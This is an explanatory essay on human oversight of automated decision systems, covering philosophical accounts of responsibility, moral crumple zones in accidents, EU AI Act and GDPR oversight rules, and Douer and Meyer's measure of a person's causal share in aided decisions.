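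Kiener and Matthias disagree less than their titles suggest. Kiener finds an abundance of responsibility because he drops the requirement that a person could foresee or prevent the harm. Everyone in his crash may be answerable while nobody is to blame, and that absence of blame is a large part of what worried Matthias. Kiener replies that once people can get proper answers, it is unclear why they would still need someone to blame, unless the answers reveal a fault. That probably depends on the harm. The applicant may accept an explanation and a late interview, but parents who have lost a child may not be content with a dozen explanations from people who are not to blame.

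Another proposal is to let certain people take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they accept it, a possibility Kiener raised in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*. For example, a hospital director might announce before a diagnostic program goes into use that she will answer for its mistakes. Critics object that words cannot create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener now replies that the director was already answerable, along with many others, and that by volunteering she permits people to turn to her without treating her unjustly. This helps with the dilemma, but the announcement gives her no more control over the program. It is most useful if she can also withdraw the program, and of very little use if she has pressured a junior doctor into making the announcement for her.

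### Control that tracks reasons and traces to a person

The Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask how to design systems and institutions so that no responsibility gap opens. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many states agreed on the principle without a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their theory on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of how people control their own actions. On that account, a person is responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who stays indoors while someone lies hurt in the street, for example, may see every reason to help, but the phobia keeps those reasons from having any effect.

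The *tracking* condition applies this idea to machines. A system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts that bear on those reasons. We can check this by asking what the system would have done if things had been different. In one of their examples, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but only by detecting snow in the background, which most of the wolf photographs had. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The hiring program has the same defect to the extent that its score depends on the microphone, because the same applicant giving the same answers would have scored higher with a better one.

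Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly praise or blame them for those effects. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who is in no state to control the car when it hits someone but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together they have all the necessary knowledge, but there is still a gap in responsibility because no one person meets both parts of the condition.

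A person can meet the knowledge and control conditions without approving each action, and approving by reflex does not meet them. People can instead exercise control in advance. For example, if self-driving cars cannot cope with cyclists, people can give the cars a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

The reasons a system responds to do not have to be the operator's. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules, not its passenger's own interpretation of them. This makes the account widely applicable but leaves open its hardest part, which is deciding whose reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge this, and they also accept that meaningful control does not guarantee a good outcome. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has control of the weapon and is therefore culpable.

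### Four conditions for an overseer

A system can meet the tracing condition through an engineer its overseer has never met. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) instead sets four conditions for the overseer to be effective at reducing risk.

*Causal power* means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not give this power, nor does a right to object if the organisation ignores objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". An unattractive option, such as halting an entire production line, is still a real one. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough, though not everything, about the risk and which action would reduce it. *Self-control* means being able to choose any available course of action and carry it out. Lack of sleep can take this ability away,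 as can a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for the interests of others.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Someone can therefore be responsible for a result without being an effective overseer. A racist who overrides an admissions program whenever it ranks people of colour highly meets all three conditions and is fully responsible for what he does, but his intentions make him useless as an overseer. Ordinary working conditions can also spoil intentions. If overseers have to file a report after every override, one who doubts an output but can't readily explain why may let it stand.

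The equation is limited because it applies to a person only at a single moment. By its terms, the drunk driver is not responsible at the time of the crash, so the equation must be combined with something like tracing to account for the earlier decision. The conditions also deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because that varies with the task. They are most useful for working out which condition a particular overseer fails to meet.

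### One recruiter at three points

Suppose the recruiter sets a cut-off score, approves the refusals of applicants who fall below it, and reviews the results once a month.

When she sets the cut-off at 60, she decides how many good applicants the firm will risk losing to avoid wasted interviews. Her causal power is large because the cut-off affects every later applicant, and she can take a week to think about it. She needs to know how many past applicants who turned out well would have scored below each possible cut-off, and whether some groups are more likely to fall below it. With such figures, she can be responsible for the policy and for the kinds of error it predictably produces, although she will never know which applicants those errors affect. Without them, her choice of 60 is arbitrary. Setting the cut-off also lets her make the system track her reasons, because she can base it on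 which mistake she considers worse. But no cut-off can correct a score that depends on the microphone. Unless she knew about that defect, responsibility for it traces to the developers, or to whoever bought the program without asking how it worked.

A reviewer who approves a single refusal in ten seconds seems to have more direct control, because a named applicant's chances depend on her approval. She has causal power over the case if she can hold the refusal back. But ten seconds is only enough to read a name, a score and a line or two of text, not to watch a video, so her epistemic access depends almost entirely on what the screen displays. If it shows a warning about poor audio and a button for setting the case aside, ten seconds may be enough. If it shows only a score of 43, she cannot tell a weak applicant from a bad recording, and it would be unfair to blame her for missing the difference.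 By the two-hundredth refusal of the afternoon, her self-control is doubtful as well. Tracing responsibility further requires finding out who set the pace. If she put off the whole pile until Friday afternoon, responsibility goes back to that decision, much as with the drunk driver. If her manager's quota allows ten seconds per applicant, it goes back to the manager.

At the end of the month, she can see patterns that no single case reveals, such as applicants with poor audio being refused twice as often as the rest. She still cannot see how the refused applicants would have done in the job, unless the firm invites a few of them anyway. She can do little about the past month apart from reopening some cases, so her causal power depends on what she can change for the next one. She would have real control if she could lower the cut-off or send garbled recordings to a colleague, but writing a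 memo that nobody has to read would be a pseudo-option. The review also changes what she can later be blamed for, because from April neither she nor a manager who has read her memo can still truthfully say, as she could in March, that they did not know about the microphones.

### Blame without control

Of these three points, the ten-second approval gives her the least control over the result, but it is the one that puts her name next to every refusal. An angry applicant or a journalist will probably find her first, which may make her a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an operator with limited control takes the blame, the technology keeps its reputation as faultless.

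At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no instrument that directly measured the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed "human error". The operators had made the accident much worse, but the designers had built a control room with misleading instruments, and the plant's managers had kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about a clogged pipe.

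Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The angle then became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back. Airbus knew the sensors were a problem and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. Elish observes that the autopilot met regulators' certification standard, which only required it to give the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, the crew was the only part of the system that could have failed.

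People are in an even worse position when they have a duty without the authority to fulfil it, which accident researchers call a responsibility-authority double bind. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. But in an Airbus's normal flight mode, the computer overrides any command that would stall the plane. This usually makes flying safer, but pilots are still responsible for an aircraft whose computer can override them. The recruiter is in a similar bind if her job description makes her responsible for fair selection but only head office can change the cut-off. She can either approve refusals she considers unfair or hold them all back and miss her deadline.

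As a partial solution, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible. If the recruiter checks, reports the problem and is overruled, responsibility moves to the people who overruled her. She may still be blamed, since few employees can turn down a role whose powers do not match its duties.

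Elish draws on a few famous accidents and mostly American news coverage, so her evidence illustrates how misplaced blame arises but doesn't show how common it is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians could not have known about the software error, and months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the press reported the story.

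People in a crumple zone are sometimes at fault. After the fatal Uber crash of 2018, investigators raised concerns that the operator had been looking at her phone or streaming a show. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that came with the car. On Kiener's account, the operator and Uber can each be fully responsible without being solely responsible.

### Feeling responsible for a drone crash

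Overseers also judge their own responsibility, and the design of a system can influence that judgment. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone. In each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and an alarm sounded. Ten seconds later, six possible actions appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

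In the first nine videos, the right action was always among the actions left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one. They then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

Faas and colleagues compared the groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers and computes a statistic, H, that increases with the differences between groups. Dividing H by the sample size minus one gives the share of the variation in ranks that is associated with group membership.

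| What participants judged | H | Share of variation between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Their own moral responsibility for the crash | 98.87 | about 36% |
| Whether they had caused it or could have prevented it | 58.58 | about 21% |
| Whether they could have foreseen it and understood it | 18.56 | about 7% |
| The AI system's responsibility | 11.35 | about 4% |
| The developer's responsibility | no significant difference | |

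Participants with only one option felt much less responsible than those with two, four or six options, and felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the latter three groups. There was no clear sign that participants with one option placed more responsibility elsewhere. The paper's abstract reports no change in judgments about the AI system, although the results include a small difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

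The one-option group also made the best and fastest decisions, as one would expect when the only available action is the right one. In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), the same team reported that having a choice made people feel more autonomous and find the task more meaningful, and that these effects grew over time. All participants could formally refuse the options the AI system left them, but did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that refusing was a pseudo-option because it could not save the drone.

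These are measurements of feeling responsible, which is different from being responsible. In the last video, no action could have prevented the crash. By the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, nobody had causal power over it, so participants with six options were no more responsible than those with one. They felt more responsible because the options looked real. Participants with several options had also made more errors in the first nine videos, so they had probably already caused avoidable crashes, which may have influenced how they judged the last one. All the participants were novices in a simulation with nothing at stake, and a professional drone operator might feel differently.

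The opposite error, not feeling responsible for a result one helped produce, is at least as likely at work. A recruiter who set the cut-off in January may feel nothing about a refusal in June, although her decision produced it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think such detachment weakens control, because people who do not regard an outcome as theirs have little motive to prevent it. This is a good reason to want overseers to feel responsible, but a designer could easily produce the feeling by adding a second button that does nothing useful, which Faas and colleagues warn against.

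Restricting the options improved accuracy only when participants had no meaningful choice left. If a real task worked the same way, the overseer would add nothing to safety and would have too little control to be responsible, even with a better interface. Faas and colleagues question whether human oversight should be required for such a task at all.

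## Where does the law require a person, and to do what?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring, and parts of medicine, education and public administration. These oversight duties do not bind anyone yet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone.

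### Five abilities an overseer must have

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly a rule about design. The provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as it stood in July 2026, lists five things an overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". These abilities are useful at different points in a person's interaction with the system.

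| What the overseer must be able to do | Where it helps | What it could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Setting limits; reviewing afterwards | She knows that poor audio lowers scores, and notices a batch of garbled transcripts |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | Choosing among options; approving or vetoing | She reads the CV before agreeing with a low score |
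| Interpret the output correctly | Choosing among options; approving or vetoing | She knows that 43 is a prediction from a transcript |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approving or vetoing; undoing | She invites an applicant despite the score, or withdraws a refusal |
| Intervene in the operation, or stop the system safely | Stopping | She halts the refusals before they go out |

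The first three abilities concern what the overseer knows, and the last two concern what she can do. These two groups roughly match epistemic access and causal power, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer.

The list does not include supplying a missing fact or correcting the criteria. A broad reading of "intervene in the operation" might cover both, but a provider could plausibly satisfy the article with a good manual, a warning, an override and a stop button. With those, the recruiter can override the low ranking of the applicant in place 140 but cannot correct the transcript, and the same fault will lower the next applicant's score.

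The list also doesn't settle whether using a power would do any good. In Faas and colleagues' drone experiment, refusing every option looks like disregarding an output, but it was only a pseudo-option. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether people can "effectively" oversee such a system.

### Two people for one match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database). The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

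How much a second person adds depends on how independent the two checks are. Suppose each checker lets one in ten false matches through. If their mistakes are independent, one in a hundred gets past both, but if the same resemblances always fool both, one in ten still does. Real pairs probably fall somewhere in between, because both people see the same photographs and know that the machine has flagged a match. Each may also leave the responsibility to the other, a risk that Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring case.

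The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty, so the exception may remove the second checker where people need one most. Under a weaker safeguard in Article 26, police who use such a system to identify people after the event still may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on its output.

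### What the employer owes

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as the recruiter's firm. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The recruiter's firm must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

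One of these duties applies early in the process, at a point Article 14 does not cover. The deployer must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the firm runs the page where applicants record their answers, it has good reason to add a sound check before the first question. That would probably help more people than an override at the end.

The provider therefore has to make oversight possible, and the deployer has to appoint someone who can do it. Neither article places a duty on the overseer herself. Her duties come from her contract, her job description and other law. This gives her some protection, because an authority investigating a failure can ask what the provider and deployer did before asking what she missed. But the deployer can organise its own resources, and the Act sets no minimum time per case. A firm that allows ten seconds per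 refusal would struggle to show that it gives the "necessary support", but an authority would have no set minimum to cite against it.

### The new dates and the missing standards

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law signed on 8 July 2026, postponed them. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The Omnibus does not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

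If a provider puts a hiring program on the market before December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For AI in regulated products, the Commission may limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent or better protection.

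The Omnibus also softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Firms must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. However, Article 26 will still require the appointed overseer to be competent.

The legislators gave the late arrival of supporting standards as one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard translates the Act's general wording into technical requirements, and a system that meets them is presumed to conform to the Act. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have begun drafting a standard that covers human oversight. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, can help a provider prepare, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

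A standard will also have to specify what counts as proof. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive empirical evaluations. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that the hiring program has an override and that its manual mentions the audio problem. In an empirical test, the inspector could insert known errors into the recruiter's ordinary work and count how many she catches. The result would hold only for that task and workload, but unlike a checklist, it would provide evidence that she reduces harm.

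### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. So an organisation needs a person either before the decision, to keep it from being solely automated, or afterwards, to review it.

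The CJEU's SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), partly closed a loophole that the word "solely" seems to leave, in which a firm lets a machine do everything and has a clerk sign at the end. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

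A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22. The judges went through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" affecting someone significantly. The judges found this broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
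2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring met this condition because it was profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases, so the score itself affected people significantly.

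The judges concluded that calculating the score is an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. They reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score to people like OQ, because it would not have made a decision. The bank could not explain it either, because it generally does not have that information.

The judges held that the decision is made when SCHUFA produces the score, before anyone at the bank opens the file. They did not need to ask whether the bank's employee had thought carefully, because a later human step does not make the scoring less automated. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring is therefore unlawful in these circumstances unless an exception applies and the required safeguards are in place.

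The result depends heavily on the Wiesbaden court's finding about "almost all cases", as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The judgment does not settle what happens if lenders refuse, say, 60 percent of people with low scores. It also has the odd consequence that, if SCHUFA calculates the same score for two banks, the score is more clearly a decision for the bank whose staff look at nothing else.

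Much of this reasoning also applies to hiring, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. If an outside company scores the videos and employers reject nearly everyone with a low score, the scoring is plausibly already a decision. The argument about missing information is weaker if the recruiter's firm runs the scoring itself, because the same company then produces the score and rejects the applicant. In that case, the recruiter's part in the rejection matters more.

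### What makes a person's involvement meaningful

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the corresponding provision for law enforcement, uses the same test, with the extent of profiling as a factor.

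The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. An organisation can therefore let a machine decide in more cases, as long as people can challenge the result and get a human to intervene. The law now requires a person after the decision instead of before it. However, an applicant who never suspects the microphone may not know there is anything to challenge.

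The ICO has been working out what "meaningful" involvement requires in practice. It published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026, and its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. For recruitment, Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises employers that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A recruiter who can only complain to head office after the refusals have gone out would meet neither condition.

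The EDPS uses a more demanding definition, though it offers this as practical advice and not as an interpretation of the law. It calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the decisions. A recruiter might study every file and agree with the software each time because it is right. She has influence and authority, so she meets the test described for British employers, but it is hard to say what she improved. An employer can show her authority with a job description, but to show improvement it has to compare the decisions with what the software would have done alone.

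Formal authority to change a system's decision can also be useless in practice. The EDPS gives the example of Poland's public employment services, which used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help each received. Advisers could formally change the category, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

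From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated system to compare tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many passed them on without a proper review because management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy. A competence test would not have revealed this problem. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the working conditions had undermined the overseers' intentions. Article 26 lists competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention intentions.

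The EDPS therefore puts much of the burden on the organisation. Overseers need decent working conditions and must be able to override the system without fearing for their position. They also need enough time for the judgment they have to make. Judging whether a photograph shows an offence, for example, takes longer than confirming that it shows someone driving.

### Does an overseer excuse a bad system?

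Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks these rules can do harm even when legislators mean well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies require. Second, because the policies assume that people can, they give agencies a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms that the agencies might otherwise have had to repair or reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer, who ends up in the moral crumple zone.

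IBM's Watson for Oncology shows how an overseer can lend support to a flawed product. The EDPS reports that some of the cancer treatments the system recommended were unsafe or incorrect. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show with empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process. Under this rule, the Polish employment services would have had to show that advisers with their actual workload could correct wrong categories. If they could not, the services would have had to redesign the advisers' jobs or give up the algorithm.

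Green's proposal places the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the machine, which seems right to the extent that the organisation also chooses the overseer's workload. It is a strong objection to appointing an overseer and then assuming that the oversight works, but a weaker one to having an overseer at all. The proposal still allows individual overseers, as long as evidence supports what they are supposed to do.

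There are also good reasons to keep human oversight of individual cases. A review board approves a system in advance and cannot know that a particular applicant will have a broken microphone. The person handling the case might notice, and can act before the refusal goes out. A person who wants to contest a decision also needs someone with the power to hear the objection and change the result. Green's proposal concerns government agencies, whose plans the public can reasonably expect to approve. It is much less clear who would hold a democratic review each time a private firm buys hiring software.

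The AI Act partly anticipates his criticism. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so a provider cannot lawfully use an overseer as a substitute for testing or decent data. Whether providers do so anyway will depend on enforcement, and regulators may be tempted to check only for a named overseer and a stop button.

An overseer may also side with her employer against the person she is supposed to protect. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals, set in hiring and lending. Some participants received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that design, and some received none. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before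 fairness. The company would therefore have to reward fairness, as well as train overseers to understand the software better.

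## How much of the outcome still comes from the person?

An overseer can have every power listed in Article 14 and still send out exactly the same refusals the software would have sent without her. To find out what she adds, her firm has to compare her decisions with the software's. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) turn this comparison into a number between 0 and 1 that measures the person's share in the outcome, which they call causal responsibility.

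### Measuring the person's share

The measure uses entropy, which in information theory is the average uncertainty about something before one knows how it turned out. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has none. A decision that goes one way in 40 percent of cases and the other way in 60 percent has 0.97 bits, so it is almost as hard to guess as a coin toss. In general,

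H(X) = −Σ p(x) log<sub>2</sub> p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of each possible result and the sum runs over all of them.

Let X be the person's choice and Y the machine's classification. H(X|Y), the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about the person's choice that remains once one knows what the machine said. The person's share is then

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The numerator equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of X and Y together. (Two later papers by the same group misprint the last term as H(X).) If the person always does what the machine recommends, knowing Y removes all uncertainty about X, and the share is 0. If the machine's output provides no information about the person's choice, the share is 1.

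Suppose a machine flags 40 of 100 items as defective. An inspector follows its output except in a random 5 percent of cases, whether or not the item is flagged. On average she rejects 38 of the 40 flagged items and 3 of the 60 others, or 41 in total. Someone who knew only that she rejects 41 percent of items would face 0.977 bits of uncertainty about each decision. Also knowing the machine's output would reduce this to 0.286 bits, because only the 5 percent chance of a departure would remain. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.29.

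The same calculation works for other rates of departure. The last column assumes the machine alone would be right in 95 percent of cases.

| How often the inspector departs from the machine | Her share of the outcome | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 95% |
| In 1% of cases | 0.08 | 94.1% |
| In 5% of cases | 0.29 | 90.5% |
| In 20% of cases | 0.73 | 77% |
| In 50% of cases | 1 | 50% |

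The share is much larger than the percentage of cases in which she departs, because a rare departure carries a lot of information. In the last row, she is in effect ignoring the machine and flipping a coin, which gives her a perfect score. So the measure reflects how independent her choices are of the machine's output, not whether they are good or whether she deserves praise or blame for them.

Some scores of 0 are just as odd. An inspector who examines every item closely and agrees with the machine each time scores 0, and so does one who always does the opposite of what it recommends, because in both cases the machine's output perfectly predicts the inspector's choice.

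An inspector can score below 1 without using the machine at all. Suppose 40 percent of items are defective, and the inspector and the machine each correctly judge 87 percent of the good items and 87 percent of the defective ones, making their mistakes independently. If she never looks at the machine's output, her score is still about 0.78, because two good judges of the same items often agree. A firm that finds a low score for a recruiter in its records therefore can't tell whether she copied the software or reached the same conclusions herself. It could find out by having her judge some applicants before she sees the software's scores for them.

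### How much a person should contribute

If either the person or the machine is much better at the task, a sensible division of labour gives the better one more influence. Douer and Meyer describe ability by sensitivity (d'), which is how well a person or machine tells two kinds of case apart. Suppose defective items are longer on average than good ones, but the two ranges of length overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. At 0, nobody could tell the items apart by length. With a threshold midway between the averages, an inspector with a sensitivity of 1 catches 69 percent of the defects and wrongly rejects 31 percent of the good items. At 2.3, the figures are 87 and 13 percent.

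Changing the threshold does not make an inspector better at telling defective items from good ones. If she starts rejecting shorter items, she will catch more defects but also throw away more good items. The right threshold depends on how common defects are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

A rational inspector aided by a machine uses two thresholds. She rejects an item on weaker evidence of her own after a warning than after an all-clear. The better the machine is compared with her, the further apart she should set the thresholds. Douer and Meyer calculate that, if person and machine weigh mistakes alike, the person's share of the outcome falls below 20 percent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero when it is three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the person's share is about 40 to 60 percent if both are good and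 60 to 80 percent if both are poor, because a poor machine provides little useful information even to a poor judge.

### What 60 students did

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared these predictions with the behaviour of 60 students at Tel Aviv University who played factory quality inspectors. Each item appeared on the screen as a rectangle. Forty percent of the items were defective, and these tended to be longer. A red or green square showed how an automatic system had classified the item. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

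Half the students saw rectangles whose lengths overlapped so much that the students' sensitivity was 1. The other half had an easier version, in which their sensitivity was 2.3. Everyone worked with two systems, one with a sensitivity of 1 and one with 2.3, and judged 100 items with each. The first 50 of each 100 were mainly for practice.

| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Student's share in theory | Measured share | Best possible sensitivity of the pair | Sensitivity achieved |
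|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The model predicted the order of the four pairings correctly, and in three of them the measured share was within 13 percentage points of the prediction. The exception was weak students paired with the strong system, who should have contributed 12 percent but contributed 46 percent. Together with the system they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, lower than the system's 2.3 alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square.

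Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability relative to the system's. When the strong system showed a red square, the item had an 82 percent chance of being defective. A weak student should then have accepted the item only if its rectangle was nearly one and a half standard deviations shorter than the average good one. In a second experiment, 30 new students with the same pairing used a cutoff of only about half a standard deviation.

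This is the opposite of automation bias, and it happened even though the students learned after every item whether they had been right, which should have helped them calibrate. A recruiter gets almost no feedback on the applicants she rejects, so she has much less chance to discover that she trusts herself, or the software, too much. The students, most of them studying engineering, were also novices at an artificial task, and professionals may misjudge themselves differently.

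The students judged their own contribution fairly accurately. On a seven-point scale, the weak students rated it at 2.5 with the strong system and 4.3 with the weak one. But these ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. Someone who has heard that a system is excellent may therefore feel that she adds little even if she often overrules it.

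### Accuracy against contribution

In the second experiment, changing the system's threshold made the students contribute more and perform worse. All 30 students had a sensitivity of 1, and both systems had a sensitivity of 2.3. One system's threshold suited the students' own gains and losses. The other system's threshold was set to let very few defects through, so it flagged about 80 percent of all items. Its green square was almost always right, but only 51 percent of the items it flagged were defective, so the students had to sort most of the items themselves.

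With the well-matched system, the students' measured share was 43 percent (12 percent in theory), and the pair reached a sensitivity of 2.0. With the cautious system, their share rose to 85 percent (73 percent in theory), but the pair's sensitivity fell to 1.0. A regulator who required a large human contribution would have to prefer the cautious system.

That result is a problem for rules that require meaningful human involvement. When a machine is clearly better at a decision and works from the same information, a person can contribute a lot to individual decisions only by making the results worse. Douer and Meyer see two straightforward options: let the machine decide alone, or keep people involved and accept some loss of performance. They warn that the compromise, in which machines keep improving but a person stays in the loop, may leave people there only to satisfy the rules. They recommend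 that regulators and designers choose case by case.

In parts of medicine the gap is already wide. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of doctors working together on a case. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the evaluation, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Whoever is making the diagnosis starts with little information, asks questions and orders tests, each at a cost. A program called the Gatekeeper supplies the answers and makes up plausible results for tests missing from the original case.

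Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of a set of difficult cases and 80 percent of a separate set from emergency departments. A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), says general physicians and internists solved 22 percent of the difficult cases unaided and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches. It says doctors correctly diagnosed 47 percent of the emergency cases.

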